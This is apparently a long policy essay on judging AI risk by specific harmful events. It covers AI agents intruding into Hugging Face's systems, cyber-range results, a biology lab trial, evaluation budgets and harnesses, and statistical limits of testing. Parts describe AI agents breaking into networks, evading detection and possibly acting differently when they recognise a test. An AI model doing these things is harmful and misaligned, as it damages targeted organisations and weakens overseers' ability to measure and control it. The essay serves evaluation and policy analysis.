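The intrusion lasted from July 9 to July 13. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions, an average of two to three a minute, and that most of them failed. The agents made up for these failures by persisting. Hugging Face said that agents like these let an attacker try many more approaches and replace failed ones faster, which leaves defenders with far more evidence to sort through. The company used its own AI to detect the intrusion and work out what had happened.

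The damage was modest. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, which appeared to relate to benchmarks, along with internal credentials, a database and some code repositories. Hugging Face said in its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Nobody died, and nothing in these accounts suggests losses close to California's $1 billion threshold.

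So the incident supports part of the argument. AI agents could get into a real company's systems while people still disagreed about AGI, but the incident doesn't confirm that they could cause a catastrophe there. It involved no criminals, so a risk model built around five of them wouldn't have included it. Hugging Face wasn't the only target of this kind. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer.

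A single hard test can give false reassurance. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype as the models involved, and Sol later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The prototype may have done the difficult parts, and AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded at Zero Energy with more time or different instructions. But real networks vary, and a model that can't break into a hardened one may still break into a weaker one. If the official had seen only Sol's Zero Energy result, she might have wrongly concluded that her hospitals were safe from it.

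Criminals were slower to use AI than the alarm in April might have suggested. In late September, software companies were patching at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Officials were still saying much the same on November 3. On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). That period overlaps with the earlier statements, so the agency presumably needed several weeks of incident reports to see the change.

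The attackers used software that security professionals had written to test clients' defences. They combined it with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The software worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. One such tool was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission. But the NCSC said none of the weaknesses exploited were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The tools were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the agency warned that future ones might not be.

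In the harm formula (attempts × probability of success × harm per success), AI seems mainly to have increased the number of attempts. It may also have raised the chance that each one succeeds, because a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years now takes minutes to find. The attackers' aims hadn't changed. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly says that AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

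This is good evidence that AI can add to harm without being AGI. It also suggests a problem with basing policy on the abilities of the newest model. The cheap open models used in these attacks were probably weaker than the ones AISI was testing, but they mattered because anybody could run them. A regulator who examined only new frontier models could have missed the rise in attacks, however well she examined them. More attacks also don't necessarily mean more damage. A thousand extra break-ins that companies contain within an hour might do less damage than one that closes a hospital.

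Defences greatly affect how much damage an attacker does, even when the attacker's ability stays the same. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that AI attackers succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time on undefended simulated networks. Adding AI defenders lowered their success rate to between 0% and 55%. In one military scenario, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attackers out of all 15 machines. On a simulated business network, the attackers still got in, but took three times as long and compromised 45% fewer machines.

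Few hospitals have an AI defender, though. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, because autonomous defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on. If he is right, these experiments give an optimistic picture of what most organisations could do this year.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hacking happens on computers, so an AI agent can do much of the work itself, whereas in biology a person still has to handle the cells. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that coding agents now write and run scripts on demand, and that the remaining technical barriers for beginners are falling quickly.

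Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps with that part. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

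The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The virus was a type that laboratories commonly use in gene therapy. Together, the tasks model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the trial simplified some of the work and left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% range from these counts runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. Righetti, who also co-authored the trial, assumed a ten-point improvement among science graduates in his bioterrorism scenario. The trial found no sign of an effect that large for these models and beginners, but his scenario concerns a future system.

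The trial was too small to rule out a more modest effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, respectively. The tasks were much harder than expected. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

There were some hints that AI helped. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

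Part of the problem was getting useful answers from the models. They often gave incorrect DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners were unlikely to notice. Four in ten participants with AI never gave it a photograph to examine. People who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

AI developers have since decided to treat newer models as reaching the lower of their weapons thresholds, which covers helping people with basic technical training. Both the trial and these decisions can be reasonable, though they may seem to contradict each other.

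The most obvious reason is that they concern different models. The trial's participants mostly used systems from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. They also studied beginners, whereas a developer has to consider people with more training, who are better at spotting wrong answers and asking useful follow-up questions.

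A trial tests whether the data are strong enough to reject the assumption that AI makes no difference, but a developer deciding on safeguards also has to consider what happens if it is wrong. Suppose it thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that its new model provides the help in Righetti's scenario. In his published figures, the increase is 12,000 expected deaths a year if nobody adds safeguards, so a one-in-ten chance of that amounts to 1,200. Adding safeguards would be sensible at that level of risk, even though a trial might well find no significant difference.

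If a company treats a model as dangerous whenever it can't rule the danger out, outsiders learn little from its decision about what the model can do. The evidence from biology is therefore mostly neutral on the prediction. Developers did find a specific question and act on it without settling what AGI is. But no public result shows a dangerous ability in biology as clearly as AISI's ranges show one in hacking, and the largest trial so far found little effect.

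### Did general ability rise too?

If hacking had improved while everything else stood still, it would be obvious that officials needed separate tests for it. That isn't what happened. AISI estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 AISI put the doubling time at 4.7 months, down from an estimate of eight months the previous November. METR's similar measure for software engineering, a related but broader skill, had been doubling every 4.2 months. Over a year, these rates multiply the length of a task by:

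2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 for cyber tasks

2^(12/4.2) ≈ 7.2 for software tasks

So before Mythos, software skills in general were growing at least as fast as hacking skills. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above the cyber trend. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, could reliably complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. About half a year later, Mythos Preview succeeded every time at all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take eight hours or more. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, which would be nearly two years of growth at February's rate. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI has timed few human experts on them, so the true jump could be smaller. AISI doesn't know whether the two models mark the start of a faster trend.

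This gives some support to people who want a general threshold. Because the two measures rose together, the year's results can't show that specific tests gave an earlier warning than a good general test would have. But officials could act on a specific test while AGI was still in dispute.

A general threshold would have worked less well in biology. By the time of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, frontier models were outperforming experts on tests of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting. An official who relied on those scores would have expected AI to help the trial's beginners a great deal, but most of those who had it never managed to assemble the DNA or produce the virus.

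## When can an assessment be wrong?

An assessment of a specific event can overstate a danger, as the biology scores did for beginners, or it can miss a real one.

### A test that stops too early

Suppose the hospital model fails to reach the records system in ten attempts. The official should check how long each attempt lasted before she treats the result as reassuring. Testers usually cap the number of tokens that a model can use on a task, partly to save money, and they count a model that hits the cap as having failed.

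When a model fails a task, the assessment shows only that it couldn't do the task within the token budget it was given. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved around 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with less than 30 million. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% on that network between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau, and UK AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond that.

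A test budget of 100 million tokens is small. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that price, 100 million tokens cost about $230. A gang that hoped to extort millions could spend $10,000 and buy more than 40 times as many. The extra tokens might not help, but a test capped at 100 million can't show whether they would.

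Token caps affect long tasks most, because the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. AISI estimated that the best models could reliably complete cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million. The cap also affects forecasts. For models from the past year, the trend in task length is about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five.

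AISI's remedy is to plot scores against computing budgets instead of reporting a single score. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve has stopped rising. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. But on HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. Extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds.

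### The software around the model

Testers connect a model to a task through software called a harness, which controls the model's inputs, memory and available actions. The choice of harness can affect the result as much as the choice of model.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a different one. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the other preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The two scores also used different reasoning settings, but this doesn't explain the gap, which was larger when both used the "high" setting: Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other, which also cost less than half as much.

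The same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in settings that make its models look good, but it also uses these settings in its own products, so its customers get something closer to the higher performance.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores. Its standard harness is reasonable for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but criminals will use whichever harness works best. For the hospital question, the official should therefore rely on the best performance that testers can get from the model. Researchers call the effort to get this performance "elicitation."

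Elicitation should probably also include people working with the model. The models AISI tested attacked Zero Energy without human help, and Zorz notes that the institute didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The hospital event involves five criminals, who could give the model a hint when it got stuck. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which can make its score too high or too low.

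### Simulated networks and written exams

Other gaps between tests and reality make models look more dangerous than they are. Zero Energy's computers had automated protection, but nobody responded when it raised an alarm. AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login details, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The models also only had to recover a scrambled form of one administrator's password, not lock any records or keep them locked for a week.

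The test network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems. The lack of old systems could make it harder to break into than a real hospital's network, where the easiest way in may be a scanner that nobody has updated in years.

A test without defenders can also hide differences between models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had perfect records on the undefended range, but their median times were 42.6 hours and 15.4 hours. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a hospital's security team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and throwing it out. An attack would then escape notice about 1% of the time at GPT-6 Astra's median and 20% of the time at GPT-6.2 Astra's. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Thesis9, and an attack that fast would escape notice 57% of the time. The real difference could be smaller, because a faster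 attacker may be easier to detect in any given hour, and only a test with defenders would show it.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, gives some reason to think that detection still matters. Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52% on evasion tasks, almost the same as Sol's 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although AISI later found that Astra could break into a network with fairly strong security. The two results may be compatible, because testers can mean different things by "hardened". The official should ask for a list of the defences tested and compare it with the defences at her hospitals.

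In April, AISI said that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. It would be sensible to penalise noisy behaviour too, since a model could set off every alarm in the earlier ranges without penalty. Zero Energy's automated protection was a step in this direction.

In biology, written tests leave out laboratory work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the early studies of biological risk from AI. One concluded that language models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but it had no comparison group that used only the internet. Two later studies, with 45 and 100 participants, included such a group and found no statistically significant advantage from AI. All of these studies judged information or plans, so even a clear advantage wouldn't have shown that anyone could carry out a plan.

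Peppin and colleagues recommended studying the whole chain, including materials, skills and laboratories. Later results support this. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, scored about 35% on a virology test on which experts averaged about 22%, yet that summer's laboratory trial found no clear benefit to beginners from models of that generation. Hands-on skill may become less of a barrier, however, because researchers are already combining AI with smart glasses and robots that help with laboratory work in real time. Officials therefore shouldn't keep discounting written scores by the same amount.

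### Two successes in ten

Even a perfectly realistic test gives an imprecise result if testers run it only a few times. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues point out that over thousands of attempts, the model's success rate might be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

This range is a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. A result at least this good would happen 2.5% of the time if the true success rate were at the lower bound, and a result at least this bad would happen 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper bound.

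| Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.25% to 45% |
| 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 1 of 100 | 0.025% to 5.4% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

Anterola and colleagues write that Mythos Preview, with 6 successes in 10, substantially exceeds GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview may well be better, but two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

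Safety test results often come without an uncertainty interval. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass/fail rates, typically with no measure of uncertainty. In Anthropic's biology trials, experts using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those without it, just under a warning level of 2 that the company had set in advance. Without an interval, nobody can tell from a result this close whether the model was really below the level.

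Anterola and colleagues try to deal with small samples in their proposed hacking threshold. A company would have to add safeguards once the lower Clopper–Pearson bound on a model's rate of complete attacks exceeded zero. They chose this rule so that the decision wouldn't depend on a single noisy result, but it still does. For one success in n attempts, the lower bound L satisfies:

1 − (1 − L)ⁿ = 0.025

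L = 1 − 0.975^(1/n)

After one success, the lower bound on the success rate is 0.25% for 10 attempts and 0.0025% for 1,000. It never reaches zero, because a model with a true success rate of zero could not have succeeded. With no successes, the bound is exactly zero. Requiring a bound above zero is therefore the same as requiring at least one success, however many attempts are made, and calculating the bound adds nothing.

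"At least one success" may still be a good rule, because a single complete attack proves that the model can carry one out, and criminals can try again. If an attack works 10% of the time, ten independent tries give a 65% chance of at least one success. But the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 1% success rate would cross the threshold about 10% of the time in a test of 10 attempts, and 63% of the time in a test of 100. Anterola and colleagues want testers to fix the number in advance, which would prevent a company from stopping the test before the model succeeds, but a company that could choose the number itself would still have a reason to pick a small one.

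Choosing the number of attempts amounts to choosing a rate, even when the threshold is set at zero so that nobody has to defend a rate such as 5%. With 10 attempts, a model has an even chance of crossing the threshold if its true rate is about 7%, and with 100 attempts, if its true rate is about 0.7%.

Choosing the rate openly would be better. If a regulator picked 5%, three successes in ten attempts would put the lower bound above it. To put the upper bound below 5%, a model would have to fail 72 times in a row. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 72 attempts would cost about $12,000, or somewhat more if failed attempts used up their whole budget. A company that trains frontier models can afford that. If 5% fell between the two bounds, the company could run more attempts or add the safeguards anyway.

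More attempts on the same network can't show how a model would do on other networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row suggest a true success rate of at least 74%, but only on one network, Zero Energy. To estimate how many hospitals are vulnerable, the official would need tests on many different networks.

### Estimates that nobody can check

Yu and colleagues suggest calling a pass rate an observed frequency instead of a probability, and adjusting it for how often people make each kind of request:

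adjusted frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

The paper applies the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, which refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 80.6% of those about violence and extremism. Requests about violence and extremism are also more common, so the formula gives about 1,500 answered requests per million for that category and 11 for self-harm. The paper prints about 11,500 for violence, apparently because of an arithmetic error. Either way, a model can have refusal rates that both look high and still answer far more requests in one category than in the other.

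Anterola and colleagues point out that none of the three quantities in the expected-harm formula (the number of attempts, the chance of success and the number of victims) can be observed for a sophisticated biological attack by a small group. Experts can make careful guesses and give ranges, but they have no past attacks to check them against.

Waiting to see whether an epidemic happens wouldn't do much to test the estimates either. In Righetti's model, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or small group is 0.15% today and about 1.0% with AI. The chance of going twenty years without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower rate and 82% at the higher one, so two decades without one would be only weak evidence against the higher figure.

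Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical threshold for biology. They wanted a test that the best models hadn't nearly mastered, that several groups had validated, and that covered every stage of an attack. They found none that met all three conditions. Anthropic's expert trials came closest, but outsiders can't repeat them.

One proposal is to use expert estimates for each stage of an attack, with a threshold that responds mainly to improvements at the stages where attackers now fail. Researchers can also test some stages safely with harmless materials, as in the laboratory trial. These tests can expose a bad estimate before anyone bases a policy on it, though they don't validate the whole model of the attack.

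Estimates for hacking use more data, though less than a precise figure might suggest. Anterola and colleagues calculated that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $68 billion a year in harm. To do this, they divided existing cybercrime into ten categories and adjusted them to add up to their starting estimate of $500 billion, so the matching total is no evidence that the categories are right.

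Some of the assessment's conclusions are more reliable than others. If the starting estimate were $100 billion, the added harm would still be about $14 billion, well over the $1 billion benchmark. But whether the added harm would stay under the benchmark if only vetted customers had access depends on the starting estimate and on untested guesses about how well vetting works.

The benchmark is only a rough reference, as the paper acknowledges, because California's law applies the $1 billion to a single incident and the paper applies it to a yearly total. The $500 billion figure is also broader than the law's measure, since it includes spending on defence. In biology, a mismatch with the law could cause dangers to be missed, because a threshold based on attacks that kill huge numbers of people might not cover one that kills 60.

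Anterola and colleagues suggest that the incident reports required by newer laws could gradually replace some of the guesses in assessments, at least for hacking.

### Companies as their own judges

A company that develops a frontier model often writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it. The company loses money if its decision delays a release.

Anthropic's upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers models that significantly help attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In April 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that, read literally, this wording meant "many models already" provided significant help. It considered that reading too literal, judged that Claude Opus 4.7 hadn't crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may have been right that the threshold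 was badly written, but a threshold does little to restrain a company that can reinterpret it after seeing the results.

Companies sometimes decide against their own interests. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "Critical", its highest cyber threshold. But outsiders still have trouble telling whether a company has judged carefully or chosen the answer that suits it.

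*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

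A low score doesn't prove that a company is careless, because Stelling and colleagues judged written commitments, not what the companies did. Some of the scoring was subjective, and the criteria came from a risk-management framework that three of them had helped develop. Several companies have also changed their policies since then. The most useful finding is probably that companies could improve a lot by copying each other. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

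Anterola and colleagues cite a separate count by METR, which found capability thresholds in nine of twelve company policies and conditions for halting development in eight. But outsiders would have struggled to check whether the companies were following their thresholds.

### A common minimum

Anterola and colleagues argue that all frontier developers should share some minimum thresholds and measure them the same way, though each company could still set stricter ones. Without a shared minimum, a careful company may lose customers to a less careful one and come under pressure to relax its rules.

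In April 2026, OpenAI's framework led to extra safeguards for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's policy required none for Mythos Preview's hacking ability. If both companies had followed a rule requiring extra safeguards for any model that could complete an attack on The Last Ones, both would have had to add them.

One proposed threshold for automated AI research is that a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than the previous trend for at least three months. The three largest companies' policies could all accommodate this wording. However, the threshold might trigger rather late, because the field would have made at least fifteen months of normal progress before anyone could confirm that a model had crossed it.

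If companies share a threshold, they may all miss a danger that the common test doesn't detect. Tests also become outdated quickly, as The Last Ones did in 2026. Anterola and colleagues therefore suggest several levels of capability, from helping with an attack to breaking into hardened targets alone, though somebody would have to keep adding harder tests.

Outside testers can check a model's hacking score. They would need much more access to check how well the safeguards work, including how often criminals get through customer vetting, how often users get around refusals, and how well the company protects the model's weights. No public body currently has the power to enforce a common minimum standard. California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own safety frameworks, which gives companies a reason to promise little in them.

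Auditors can have conflicts of interest too. An auditing firm that depends on a developer for fees or access may hesitate to give it bad news. Auditors would be more independent if a regulator assigned them and the developer couldn't stop them from publishing their findings.

### Do AGI tests avoid these problems?

A law that defined AGI as a score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would have covered GPT-6 Astra with one harness but not with the other. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, so even the choice of harness involves a view about what AGI is.

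AGI tests also leave out much of the real world. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, and that a near-perfect score isn't proof of AGI. Its human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public. Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, but somebody who defines AGI by comparison with top professionals would need a different baseline.

The evidence for a claim that one system is AGI may also come from several systems. AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests and found that some had results only from earlier GPT models. Around the time of the AGI announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof and that Astra only formalised and checked it.

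Conflicts of interest are at least as strong for claims that AGI has arrived. OpenAI sells Astra and NVIDIA sells the chips that run such models, so executives at both companies had commercial reasons to announce that AGI had arrived.

AGI tests don't predict a harmful event, so running one doesn't require estimating how many criminals will attack or how much damage they will do. But the official would still need those estimates to decide what an AGI result meant for her hospitals.

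## Which harms does a list of events miss?

An official with perfectly accurate tests would still miss any harm that isn't on her list. She can fix some of these omissions by rewriting the list, but a few harms are hard to describe as events.

### A thousand small attacks

Suppose criminals use a model to attack 1,000 clinics over a year, and each clinic loses $5 million. The losses total $5 billion. California's definition of catastrophic risk sets a threshold of $1 billion in damage, but it counts only the damage from a single incident, so these attacks wouldn't qualify no matter how many there were.

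A lawyer might argue that the attacks were one incident, especially if one gang launched them all in a weekend through the same software flaw. The argument would be much harder to make if forty gangs had worked separately over a year.

Reported cybercrime is even more spread out. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints reporting $16.6 billion in losses, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound on the real harm. The average loss was about $19,300, so roughly 52,000 losses of that size would add up to $1 billion.

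There is still a decent case for counting single incidents, because one enormous attack can overwhelm insurers and police who deal with separate small losses every week. For example, if 1,000 clinics close on different days, their patients can go to the clinic in the next town, but not if all the clinics close on the same day.

Small incidents are also easier to count. If a country normally has 10,000 such attacks a year and they are independent, the yearly total has a standard deviation of about 100 (the square root of 10,000), so an extra 1,000 would stand out. Real attacks come in clusters and vary more than this, but the rise would probably still be visible. A disaster with a one-in-ten chance each year might not appear in the statistics for a decade. However, the count wouldn't show whether AI caused the rise, and the clinics would already have lost the $5 billion.

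Lawmakers could add a yearly total to the definition. The expected-harm formula already works this way, so it would include the 1,000 attacks. But a yearly total depends heavily on how many people use a model. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and one in 10,000 loses $10,000 in a year by following its bad advice. The total is $1 billion. A rival has a million users, and one in 1,000 loses the same amount, for a total of $10 million. A $1 billion yearly limit would apply to the first company, whose chatbot is ten times safer for each user, but not to the second. The regulator would also need to know the rate of harm per user, and how much those people would have lost by taking advice from another source.

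### One user at a time

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of the chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go ahead, including claims that the chatbot was a defective product.

The catastrophe definitions don't cover a case like this. If a hundred other families lost a child in the same way, in separate homes and conversations, this would probably count legally as a hundred incidents with one death each. The company might also be too small to fall under California's strictest rules, which apply only to frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue (Center for Data Innovation, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*).

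A low rate of failure can still affect many people. In Yu and colleagues' worked example, an older model would answer roughly 11 requests about self-harm in every million requests of all kinds. At a billion requests a day, that comes to about 11,000 a day. Most of those answers might do no harm, but a test of whether the model can help kill 50 people at once would not show whether they do.

People who favour narrow frontier laws reply that other laws deal with such harms. The Center for Data Innovation argues that discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data belong under a separate set of rules, such as Colorado's statute on automated decisions and Illinois's amendments to its Human Rights Act. These rules apply to how people use a system, regardless of what went into building it. An employer that rejects job applicants with a biased model can break these rules even if the model is small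 and cheap.

This reply works fairly well for Garcia's case, because the victim and the company were identifiable and the conversations left a record. A court can also consider a kind of harm that no legislator had thought of. But a lawsuit comes after the injury and can take years, so it protects later users only if companies change their products in response.

The reply is much weaker for the 1,000 clinics. Rules about use can restrain employers and hospitals, but they are unlikely to deter a ransomware gang, which is already breaking the law. The clinics could try to sue the developer, but they would have to show which model the gang used and that better safeguards would have stopped the attack. If the gang ran an open model on its own computers, the developer would have no record of how the gang used it. When a million people lose $20 each, few of them will sue, although a consumer regulator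 or a class action might recover some of the money.

A list of events can leave a harm to another law only if that law exists. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that would have suspended many such laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. An official who leaves a harm off her list because another law covers it should check who would enforce that law and whether they could get the evidence.

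### Harms that build up

The philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or its long-term potential, as a single decisive event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive view of AI risk. In the usual version, an artificial superintelligence takes an action that people can't reverse.

Kasirzadeh describes accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms add up until they pass a critical threshold. People usually treat these harms as matters of ethics or social policy, and none of them looks like a threat to humanity when it happens. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how such disruptions could gradually weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe.

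Suppose a hospital's staff can run it on paper for seven days if the computers fail. As AI takes over record-keeping and experienced clerks leave, they lose one day of this ability each year. After four years, they could still manage a three-day outage. After five, they could last only two days, so the same outage would be dangerous. This could happen even if the attackers and their AI model hadn't improved, so an official who tested only the model would find no change.

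Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument about society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). It goes roughly like this:

1. Companies and governments depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, which is part of why they serve people's interests.
2. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute, competition pushes them to use it in place of people.
3. They then depend less on people, who lose influence over them.
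4. People can't easily use one institution to correct another, because they are losing influence over all of them.

No step requires a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough, and each decision may be sensible on its own. A company that refuses to automate might go bankrupt, and a tax office that processes returns in a minute benefits almost everybody. But Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an existential catastrophe.

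*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This is a substantial assumption, because people who are losing their jobs keep the vote for a long time, and they can strike, boycott products or elect a government that taxes automation. A slow harm gives them more time to respond than a sudden one. But a country that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, so people might see the problem clearly and still not stop it.

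An official could restate part of gradual disempowerment as an event. The 2025 pathway analysis traces a chain from more capable AI to wider use, then to people losing economically viable jobs, and then to people who can't afford basic needs. The last link could be written as "Within ten years, the share of working-age adults whose earnings don't cover food and housing doubles, mainly because AI does the work they used to do." This event has a scale, a time window and a cause. It has no single actor, but a statistics office could measure most of it.

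A rule that measures change over too short a period can miss a slow decline. Suppose workers in a country receive 60% of national income, and their share falls by one percentage point a year. A rule triggered by a five-point drop within a year would never take effect, however long the decline lasted, while one triggered by a share below 50% would take effect after eleven years. The official could also track the decline itself and ask after three or four years what is causing it, since workers' share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

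Political influence is harder to measure. One possible measure is how often civil servants overrule an AI system's recommendations on benefit claims. If the rate falls from 10% to 1%, the system may have improved, or the civil servants may have stopped reading the files. Secretly adding some wrong recommendations and counting how many they catch could show which has happened. But this test wouldn't show whether voters still have any influence over the rules for benefits.

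A company could not take any of these measurements by testing a model before release. Each new model might replace only a few more workers than the last, so no single release would be responsible for the outcome. Much of the risk management in the pathway analysis therefore happens after release, in how society adopts AI and whether people's basic needs are met. For the hospital, the useful measure is how long the staff can cope when the official switches off the computers in a yearly drill.

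### Harms nobody has described

An assessor can test for an event only after somebody has thought of it. A risk model of criminal attacks, for example, wouldn't have covered OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face.

Open-ended testing can catch some of the harms that a list misses. Testers explore a model without a fixed list of harms and record whatever worries them. They might let it run a simulated business for a month, or ask nurses, accountants and teenagers to use it. This can reveal problems that specialists in hacking and virology would not think to look for.

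It works badly for rare problems. If testers examine n randomly chosen conversations and find no example of a problem, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is approximately:

3 / n

If a problem doesn't appear in 10,000 test conversations, it could still occur in 0.03% of conversations. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 30,000 cases daily. Skilled testers can do better by looking in likely places, but then they again rely on their imagination.

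Incident reports can fill some of the gap because millions of users try things that testers don't. After Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, any other company could add the same kind of event to its own list. Reports can even give a rough idea of how much remains undiscovered. The Good–Turing method, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed, estimates the chance that the next report will be of a new kind:

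number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of reports

If a regulator has 500 reports, and 25 kinds of incident appear only once among them, the chance that the next report describes a new kind of incident is about 25/500, or 5%. This estimate assumes that future incidents resemble past ones, which is doubtful when new models come out every few months. It also doesn't show how severe a new kind of incident would be.

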